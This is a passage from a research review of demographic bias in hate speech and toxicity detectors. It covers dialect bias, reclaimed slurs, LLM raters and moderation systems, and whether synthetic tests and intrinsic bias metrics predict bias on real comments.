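Researchers increasingly use language models as raters, since they are faster and cheaper than people. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whose judgements these models reproduce. They had 23 downloadable models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers with the spread of answers from a group of human raters:

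Similarity = 1 − D/4

D is the smallest total movement needed to turn one spread into the other, where each share of probability is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Identical spreads score 1, and spreads at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

When not told whom to imitate, instruction-tuned models gave ratings that were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black raters by an average of 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the rating scale. Their ratings were also closer to those of college-educated raters than to those of less educated ones. If a benchmark builder uses such a model as a neutral rater, these leanings become part of the reference labels.

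Telling a model to answer as a member of a group often made its offensiveness ratings less similar to that group's. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person, similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, and the equivalent fall for Black women was 0.087. The models exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.05 above the average for all raters, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Larger models matched human raters better overall but were no better at answering as a member of a group. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

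Cai and Zafarani also found that describing the rater in the prompt lowered AUC in five of six tests on models without further training.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, are more optimistic. They had two commercial models classify 1,200 ToxiGen statements about six groups, in the role of either a member of the targeted group or an outsider. When the role was described in one line, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate as a member than as an outsider for every group, but it was most accurate with no role. With no role, it missed 46% of the hate against women, compared with 60% in the role of a woman and 69% in the role of a man.

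Longer biographies usually improved Gemini's accuracy, but with them its "Black" characters missed 27% of the hate against Black people, compared with 18% for its "White" characters. The reference labels came from ToxiGen's crowd workers, who were not matched to the six groups. A character that perfectly reproduced a group's judgement would therefore have been marked wrong wherever the group disagreed with the crowd workers.

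## Can a benchmark see who is speaking?

Raters usually judge a post without knowing who wrote it, and most fairness benchmarks don't record the author either. They sort posts by the groups that the text mentions or attacks. Sorting this way can't show whether a detector flags harmless posts more often when members of a particular group write them, because most posts don't name the author's group.

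Suppose a detector screens 1,000 harmless posts by Black authors and 1,000 by white authors. Fifty posts in each set mention Black people, and the detector treats those the same whoever wrote them. It is stricter with everything else that Black authors write, perhaps because of their dialect:

| Harmless posts | Flagged, by Black authors | Flagged, by white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Black people | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
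| All others | 57 of 950 (6%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Total | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

A benchmark based on mentions compares the 10% with the rate for all other posts, which is 4%. If the developers bring the 10% down to 4%, the benchmark no longer shows any bias. But the detector then flags 5.9% of Black authors' harmless posts and 2.1% of white authors', so the gap between authors is still 3.8 points.

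### Substitutes for a known author

Most research on this question uses tweets, and Twitter users don't usually state their race, so researchers usually use dialect as a substitute. In 2016, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor matched about 59 million American tweets with census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. They then trained a model to identify words typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Given a new tweet, the model estimates how much of its wording is typical of each group. Researchers either use these estimates directly or assign each tweet to its most probable dialect, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes experiments of both kinds.

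The model measures wording, not race. Many Black Americans don't use African American English in every post, or at all, and some people who aren't Black use it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's estimates and the race that Twitter users reported in a survey. One reason may be that a single tweet contains few clues. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes recognising dialect from text as "tricky and contended" and prefers dialect labels from human annotators.

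In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020), Huang, Xing and colleagues objected to inferring users' demographic groups from the same text a detector has to classify, since any difference between the groups might then come from the words used to define them. They instead used Face++, a commercial face analysis service, to estimate age, race and gender from users' profile photos. Their analysis covered existing hate speech datasets in five languages, including 83,077 English tweets.

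To check the estimates, the researchers had crowd workers look at photos of 50 users per language. Face++ matched the workers' majority view for 94% of users on gender, 88% on race and 83% on age. For race in English, the figure was 90%, with a confidence interval of roughly 82% to 98%. But the workers were also guessing from a photo, so the check measures only how often people and software agree about how someone looks. The race comparison also had only two groups, white and non-white, so it can't isolate Black users.

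Asking people their race is more accurate than inferring it. Sap and colleagues used a survey in which 4,132 people gave their race and Twitter handle, yielding 5.4 million tweets. But only 374 of the participants were African American. The tweets also have no hate speech labels, so researchers can compare how often a detector flags each group's tweets, but not how often it is wrong.

### The 2019 studies of African American English

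Two studies from 2019 found that detectors of the time flagged African American English more often than other English. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the second sentence means the same thing in African American English and isn't an insult.

They then trained small neural networks on two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. One network wrongly classified 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English (English typical of mostly white areas). The other wrongly classified 26% and 4.5% as abusive. The first network was still more accurate on African American English overall, at 94% against 88%, probably because workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so mistakes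 on the few non-offensive ones hardly affected overall accuracy.

Most of these errors involved the label for offensiveness, not the one for hate speech. The first network wrongly labelled 0.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 3.8% of white-aligned tweets. The second had a small gap in the other direction, with 1.7% for African American English and 0.8% for white-aligned tweets. A platform that bans hate speech but allows swearing would therefore have seen much less of this bias than appears in the headline figures, if it kept the offensive and hate speech labels separate.

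Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-counting detector on each of five datasets. They ran the detectors on tweets from users whose language was, on average, at least 80% typical of Black or of white areas:

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
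| 16,849 tweets found with 17 terms | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 tweets labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 24,783 tweets found with a dictionary of hate terms | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 tweets found with ten keywords and phrases | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 91,951 tweets, partly a random sample | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

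Racism, in the first dataset, was the only label that a detector applied less often to black-aligned tweets (0.1% against 0.3%). Labels from activists didn't prevent the disparity. However, nobody had labelled the tweets in the comparison, so these figures are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates. They indicate bias only if the two groups' tweets are about equally abusive.

The gap is smaller when tweets are grouped by their authors' self-reported race, which doesn't require a dialect model. The first network that Sap and colleagues trained gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets, a gap of about 20 points. For tweets by self-identified African American and white authors, the averages were 20% and 13.5%, a gap of 6.5 points. This difference makes sense if many tweets by Black authors contain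 little African American English, and it means that the dialect gap is a poor estimate of the average Black user's experience.

Huang and colleagues also found modest gaps. They reported equality differences, which for two groups equal the difference between the groups' error rates. In English, the false positive rates of their three working detectors differed by 3 to 6 points between white and non-white authors, though the measure doesn't show which group had the higher rate. Wrong guesses from photos would shrink the gap, but not by much. If Face++ put a random 10% of each group in the other one, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4. A fourth detector had a gap of less than 1 point because it was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.58.

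### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

The dialect studies may be measuring swear words rather than dialect. The version of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. If the dialect model treats that word as a sign of African American English and the detector treats it as a sign of abuse, a tweet containing it will be classified as both, whatever else it contains. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out.

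They tested it in part by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word, the disparity in hate speech labels reversed slightly. The detector trained on the dictionary-based dataset flagged 58% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the b-word (a slur against women), the detector trained on the largest dataset flagged 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of white-aligned ones, a wider ratio than in the full comparison.

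Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the n-word and the b-word account for. In the dictionary-based dataset, the n-word appears in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and the detector flags 58% of those as hate speech, which contributes 1.3 percentage points. For white-aligned tweets, the contribution is 0.1 points. The 1.2-point difference is about 40% of the 3-point gap, and including the b-word hardly changes that share. The share is similar for hate speech labels in the largest dataset, but for the "offensive" and "abusive" labels, the two words together account for less than a fifth of the gap. Other swear words could explain some of the rest.

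Topic may matter too. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) grouped the tweets in the largest dataset by topic and examined how each topic related to abuse labels and to estimated dialect. This method can identify topics that are more common in African American English and that raters also tend to call abusive. It can't show whether the raters were right, and it still relies on the dialect model.

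Huang and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for slurs. In their English data, the n-word and the b-word were among the words that best identified white authors. They took this as evidence that inferring race from text had misled earlier work. That conclusion is doubtful, because the words that best identified non-white authors included "feminism" and "freebsd", an operating system, which suggests that a few arguments in the source datasets influenced the result. Their non-white group also combined Black, Asian and Latino authors.

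Even if swearing explains most of the dialect gap, the detector may still be wrong. "His ass" isn't hostile in the example above, and a user whose post is removed for it is no better off if the detector reacted to the word rather than the dialect. The objection holds only if the extra flagged tweets really are more abusive, which depends on the reference labels.

Sap and colleagues tested the labels by having crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the tweet, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The rate fell to 33% when they saw the estimated dialect, and to 30% when the instructions also encouraged them to think about the author's likely race. So at least some of the original labels depended on what raters didn't know. But three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their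 answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a detector to recognise toxic text while relying less on signs of African American English. They report far fewer false positives on text in that dialect and little loss of performance elsewhere, so a detector evidently needs little information about dialect to recognise abuse.

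These results are now mostly of historical interest because the detectors were word counters and small neural networks. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on the two 2019 studies for its account of dialect bias. Those studies show how labels can introduce this bias, but not how large it is in a current language model.

### Reclaimed slurs

The same slur can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend, so the text alone may not determine the right label. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. Pride reclamation turns a slur into an acceptable name for the group, as happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, group members use the word with one another to show closeness, but it remains unacceptable from others. A detector could learn to accept "queer" from anyone, but that rule would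 not work for the n-word.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied how members of the affected groups judge such posts. Their corpus, IYKYK, has 300 English texts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, a slur against gay men). They cite Dorn, Kezar and colleagues' 2024 study of gender-queer authors as evidence that detectors disproportionately flag slurs that LGBTQIA+ people have reclaimed, and they extended its method to women and Black people.

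For each text, raters said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was directed at and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. Comparing these two answers shows how much raters' judgments depend on the author's group membership, although the corpus doesn't record who wrote the texts.

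Agreement among raters was very low. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across seven questions, alpha averaged 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. One of the seven, an optional question about secondary context, produced almost no agreement. Raters agreed most on whether a use was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33). Alpha was 0.17 to 0.20 for whether to report a post by a member of the group.

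The lowest alpha values may not mean that raters disagreed, because alpha can be near zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 95% of answers are "yes" and the rest are scattered at random, two raters agree about 90% of the time but alpha is about zero. That might explain the alpha of −0.06 for reporting outsiders who use the n-word.

Raters sometimes disagreed because context was missing. One rater took a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another person thought it was nonsense. Raters can also disagree about who belongs to the group. In an interview, a trans participant described the f-word as a term that gay men had reclaimed, and so as other people's language.

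For the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to raters' judgements about outsiders. The average distance between its identity attack score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.14 when raters assumed the author wasn't Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was. Perspective's scores aren't true probabilities, so neither distance means much alone. But the scores were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from raters changing their answers. For the f-word, the two distances were almost equal, and for the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the judgements about insiders.

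The corpus is small and unusual. Only 21 people rated it, six to nine for each slur. Chance and colleagues recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, gave them no training and don't claim that the raters represent their communities. The researchers chose texts that another detector had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, which leaves out the middle of the range. Nearly half the texts come from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool a detector, so some of the texts never had a real speaker.

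### Eight language-model systems on the same posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the corpus to test eight possible replacements for Perspective. Four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). Each had to classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, and the raters' majority view served as the reference label.

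About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. Neither general-purpose models nor moderation systems were consistently better.

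Chance and Chang conclude that the systems serve Black users worst. Disagreement among the raters who labelled the data is another possible reason for this pattern. When Chance and colleagues treated both kinds of reclamation as one answer, agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems' results follow the same order. If raters agree about the n-word no more than they would by chance, their majority vote is partly arbitrary, and even an excellent detector would struggle to match it.

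Some failures don't depend on those labels. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it hardly distinguished between them. But it was built mainly to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang treated its "harmful request" output as a classification of the use as derogatory. The result is a reason not to repurpose WildGuard for this task, but it doesn't prove that WildGuard fails at its intended purpose. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

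The longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It also included an instruction, absent from the short prompt, to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the raters had done when they judged reclamation. The longer prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Some of the improvement may come from the information about the speaker and not from the definitions.

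For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence to its hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the score of about 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would get. The added sentence lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The change mostly made the model more lenient overall, including towards real attacks.

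With 100 texts per slur, an accuracy of 50% has a confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, so small differences between systems could be due to chance. GPT-4o and the other general-purpose models are also several generations old. The Annenberg School for Communication described a larger test of 1.3 million generated sentences, including some positive ones such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slurs as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. These sentences show how a system reacts to a word, but they aren't examples of reclamation, since nothing indicates who is speaking.

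### Showing the model a speaker

Multimodal language models can process images as well as text, so they can consider a name or a profile photo beside a post. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested whether they use this information as people do. Davidson ran a conjoint experiment, independently varying the slur, the user's demographics and other details in made-up posts to estimate the effect of each. The models received a hate speech policy, and Davidson compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people.

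Larger, more advanced models made context-sensitive decisions that were close to human judgement. An earlier version of the research, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that GPT-4o considered the author's race when deciding whether a reclaimed slur broke the policy. Biases related to demographics and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. Prompts could increase models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it. Some models also reacted strongly to visual signs of identity.

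This is more encouraging than the IYKYK results, but the two tests measure different things. Davidson's models had information about the speaker and had to match the general pattern of people's decisions, not a majority vote on ambiguous texts. Agreement with people also doesn't prove fairness, because people may themselves treat some speakers unfairly.

Information about the speaker can also make a model less fair. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, gave four models the same statements with different speakers. The models were far more likely to call a statement "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. Pictures of the speaker reduced this gap but did not remove it. All four models were fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which fits Davidson's finding that smaller models are more biased.

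Profile photos are an unreliable source of such cues. They can be misleading or fake, and anyone could use someone else's photo to make a slur look reclaimed. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even to improve detection, because it supports surveillance. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and involving the affected communities in writing policy. The reviewers would often disagree, as the IYKYK raters did, so the policy would need to specify what happens to a post when they do.

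## Do synthetic tests and real comments show the same bias?

Synthetic tests are cheap and easy to control, but developers need to know how a detector treats real comments. Suppose two detectors wrongly flag harmless texts about groups A and B more often than other harmless texts, with these gaps in percentage points:

| | Templates, group A | Templates, group B | Real comments, group A | Real comments, group B |
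|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 20 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Detector Y | 10 | 2 | 11 | 6 |

Both tests show that group A is treated worse. But the gaps differ in size, and detector Y is fairer than X on templates but less fair on real comments. If Y is a repaired version of X, the repair reduced bias on templates but increased it on real comments. So two tests that identify the same group as worst treated may still differ on the size of the gaps, which system is fairest, or the effect of a repair.

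### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on both the template sentences and Civil Comments. Between the two versions, Jigsaw had added harmless training examples, most of them short, that contained words such as "gay".

The template results for six of the 50 identity words were:

| Word | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative AEG, first version | Negative AEG, sixth version |
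|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| male | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.25 |

The repair nearly solved the problem as measured by BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences about other groups. But harmless sentences containing "gay" still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences, which is the comparison negative AEG measures.

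On Civil Comments, the AUCs were lower and varied more between groups than on the synthetic test. Borkan and colleagues concluded that real data reveal more bias than synthetic data, and that the groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both tests.

Synthetic tests and real comments clearly show the same bias for gay and lesbian people, but the match is weaker for other groups. Borkan and colleagues list Black people, gay people and Jewish people among the groups with the most bias towards toxicity on real comments. On templates, the BPSN AUC for "black" was almost perfect in both versions, and no religious term was among the 20 lowest-scoring words. A developer who looked only at BPSN AUC on templates would have found only one of these three problems, although the negative AEG for "black" was some warning of another.

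Real comments are harder to classify than synthetic ones, and their labels are less reliable. This lowers AUC for every group, including groups the model treats fairly, so a lower AUC alone does not show more bias. The greater variation in AUC between groups is better evidence of more bias, although some of it may be noise from small groups.

One difference between the template and real-comment results is too large to dismiss this way. On templates, the model's first version separated toxic sentences containing "gay" from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. On real comments of under 100 characters about gay and lesbian people, its scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. The template test showed that the model scored harmless sentences about gay people too high, but not that it could barely tell abuse from ordinary conversation in short real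 comments about them.

### Strong correlations on other tasks

The newer *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers tested whether language models judge the same sentence differently when it names a different politician, party, company or news source. They took sentences from four existing datasets, replaced the name with a blank, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite any sentence that still contained clues such as gender or place. GPT-5.1 also wrote a synthetic set of sentences for each task. The researchers then put every name into both sets and calculated how favourably a model treated each name on average.

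For two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the correlations between the synthetic and real scores in English were:

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards politicians, in news | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment towards parties, in news | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Stance on politicians, in tweets | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment towards companies, in financial texts | 0.94 | 0.80 |
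| Fake news detection, by news source | 0.88 | 0.74 |

In Russian and Chinese, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so a model that is harsh on a politician in generated sentences also tends to be harsh on the same politician in sentences people wrote.

None of these tasks is hate speech detection, and the difference matters because the name in a sentence sometimes changes whether it is hate speech. Elbouanani and colleagues chose sentences whose correct label doesn't depend on the name.

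The "real" side of the comparison is also more controlled than ordinary comments, because every name appears in the same sentences. The correlation therefore shows that sentence style makes little difference. It doesn't show whether a swap test predicts errors on what people actually write about each group, which was the harder test applied to Perspective on Civil Comments.

The correlations also don't measure the size of a bias. Before averaging, Elbouanani and colleagues rescaled the scores for each sentence to have the same spread, so the correlation would be the same even if names changed the model's scores twice as much in synthetic sentences as in real ones. The study therefore supports using synthetic tests to find which names a model treats worst, at least on similar tasks. But at the lowest correlation, 0.74, the two sets of scores share only about 55% of their variation.

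### The size of a gap and the choice of a system

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tested three toxicity detectors, built on the small language models ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw's comments and on an altered version of them. The researchers altered the comments by swapping identity words so that, for example, comments about white and Asian people also appeared as comments about Black people. The altered set falls between templates and real comments, since people wrote the sentences but not always about the group named.

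For each characteristic, they measured the gap between a marginalised group, or the average of several, and a dominant one. The gaps in false positive rates, in percentage points, were:

| Detector | Original: gender | Original: race | Original: religion | Swapped: gender | Swapped: race | Swapped: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
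| RoBERTa | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

RoBERTa had the largest gaps for gender and race on the original comments and the smallest on the swapped ones. The study also compared gaps in true positive rates and in AUC, making nine comparisons. The fairest detector was the same on both sets in three of the nine, the number expected by chance with three detectors. But most of the differences are under one point and could easily change if the researchers retrained the detectors. Neither set can therefore reliably separate three similar detectors, though both might still identify one that was much worse.

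The gaps in missed toxic comments were larger, and swapping shrank some and widened others. For gender, they fell from 8–11 points on the original comments to 3–4 on the swapped ones. For religion, RoBERTa's gap rose from 3 points to 16. Swapping removes differences in what people write about each group, which can shrink a gap or reveal one that those differences had hidden. It can also make some of the original labels wrong. So a developer can't use the size of a gap on altered text to estimate its size on real comments.

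Templates can also be too easy to show which of two detectors is less biased. For Perspective's sixth version, 18 of the 20 lowest-scoring words had a BPSN AUC of at least 0.98, and 14 of them had 1.00 after rounding, which leaves little room for a better detector to score higher. Two detectors could both score 1.00 on the templates even if one had a gap of 2 points on real comments and the other had a gap of 15.

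Small differences just below the maximum don't help much, because they are mostly noise. Suppose that several detectors' true template scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, while the error in measuring each score has a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest correlation with real-world bias that a researcher could then expect to observe is

√(0.005² / (0.005² + 0.01²)) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

even if the true scores predicted real-world bias perfectly. An easy test can still rule out a detector that fails it, as the first version of Perspective did. It can't rank detectors that pass.

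Harder synthetic tests avoid this ceiling, but their rankings may still differ from those on real comments. Of the three models that Goyal and colleagues trained on different raters' labels, the one with the highest AUC on HateCheck had the lowest on Civil Comments. That result compares overall performance, not gaps between groups. No study described here ranks many hate speech detectors by fairness on both kinds of text, so whether the two rankings agree remains largely untested.

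### Does a repair help on both?

The repair of Perspective seemed broadly successful on templates, but Borkan and colleagues found that on real comments it helped mainly with short ones. Perspective's sixth version did better than its first on short comments for most groups and on most measures. Results did not improve for Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths.

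This pattern is consistent with how the repair worked. Jigsaw had found that the imbalance in its training data was worst among short comments, so it added the most examples there. Template sentences are also short, so they test the repair where it is strongest. The first version had also been more biased on short comments than on long ones, so there was more bias to remove. The repair did reduce bias on real comments, but the template scores exaggerated the extent of the improvement.

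Retraining to reduce bias can also fit a detector too closely to a test. Elsafoury and colleagues retrained their detectors on comments with swapped identity words, then tested them on comments altered by the same method. RoBERTa's gap in missed toxic comments for religion fell from 16 points to 0.3, but because the training and test comments were altered in the same way, this is weak evidence that the gap would shrink on unaltered comments. Even on the altered test comments, retraining widened RoBERTa's false positive gap for race from 0.3 points to 1.8.

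Liu and Avci's placeholder method, the clearest case of a repair that failed to carry over, looked perfect on template sentences but made the detector worse on real comments. An improvement on templates therefore justifies testing a repair on real comments of different lengths, but can't replace that testing.

### Can bias inside a language model predict bias in a detector?

Developers often build a detector by taking a language model trained on general text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled comments. Older detectors started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. If researchers could measure bias in these models or embeddings, they could predict which detectors would be unfair before anyone built them.

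The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a common measure of bias in word embeddings, compares how close two sets of words are to two others. For example, it can test whether male words are closer to career words and female words to family words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in hate speech detectors. They made embeddings more or less biased, built a detector on each, and compared its performance on tweets targeting men versus women. They did the same in Spanish with tweets targeting women versus migrants.

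The English results showed no overall relationship. When the researchers changed bias by adjusting the embeddings after training, higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in recall, the share of hate that the detector finds. When they changed the text used to train the embeddings, the relationship reversed. In Spanish, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow set of conditions, and the researchers attributed it to noise.

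In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) reasonably objected that a link between men and careers is a different bias from a link between women and hatefulness, so there was little reason to expect one to predict the other. They chose new word lists from the data used to test each system and repeated the experiment with 45 modified embeddings.

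The change raised correlations for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, from near zero to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech detection, they stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Only one of those 12 correlations was statistically significant, and that could be chance. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task may be the reason, because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. WEAT measures associations between words, whereas a detector has to judge how a whole text uses them.

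Larger language models give a similarly mixed picture. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models. For each, they calculated how much an internal bias score varied between groups and how much the false positive rate of a detector built on the model varied. They first used lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, then lists drawn from toxic and harmless comments:

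| Test data | Groups compared by | Correlation, pleasantness words | Correlation, toxicity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | Gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| | Race | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Religion | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| HateXplain | Gender | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| | Race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| | Religion | 0.23 | 0.43 |

All six correlations rose when the internal measure used toxicity words, so a mismatch between the measures was part of the problem. But only one of the six reaches about 0.46, the threshold for statistical significance with 19 models.

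The choice of real posts also matters. A second internal measure had a correlation of 0.73 with racial gaps on HateXplain and −0.37 with racial gaps on Jigsaw's comments. If two sets of real posts can give opposite results, a synthetic test can't agree with both. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a related problem outside hate speech, where a strong relationship between internal and task-level gender bias disappeared when the researchers measured the internal bias on a different dataset.

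A language model's internal bias may not cause the detector's bias, even where the two correlate. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments. The detector tended to be most biased on the identity words that RoBERTa associated with negative descriptions, with a correlation of 0.59. But when they scrambled part of RoBERTa or skipped its general training, the internal bias changed drastically while the detector's bias changed only a little, and the detector's largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

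Their explanation is that the general text and the labelled comments contain the same prejudices. In a statistical model that included both, a rise of one standard deviation in a word's negative associations went with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate. A 10% rise in the share of the word's mentions in the labelled comments that were toxic went with a 6.3% rise. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the experiments with BERT and also found that the labelled data mattered more.

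The language model still has some influence on bias. In both studies, removing identity words from the labelled comments reduced bias only if the model had not already been trained on general text. Baksi and colleagues suggest that BERT had already learned from such text that "gay" often appears in insults, so the detector could treat the word as toxic without seeing it in a labelled comment.

Reducing bias in the starting model can also help, depending on the method. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a language model on a task such as hate speech detection while penalising bias, then fine-tuning it on new data without the penalty. The resulting detectors were less biased than detectors fine-tuned without the first stage. This is compatible with Steed and colleagues' results, because the first stage changes how the model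 performs a task as well as which words it associates.

More recent work suggests that the answer may depend on whether the bias affects the targets of hate speech or the people whose writing is being judged. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, found that internal bias measures predicted how often detectors missed attacks on women, Black people and Asian people compared with attacks on men or white people. The measures did not predict bias against writers from particular groups. The finding about targets rests on only three sets of embeddings, each tested in its original form and after two kinds of debiasing, which had inconsistent effects.

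Almost all of these studies used detectors fine-tuned on labelled comments. An operator who gives a general-purpose language model written instructions may skip fine-tuning, so there may be no labelled comments to outweigh what the model learned earlier. The model's internal bias could therefore matter more. But the operator can also test the model on real comments without first building a detector, and so has less need to predict its behaviour from word associations.

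## Do benchmark scores hold up on a representative sample of a platform?

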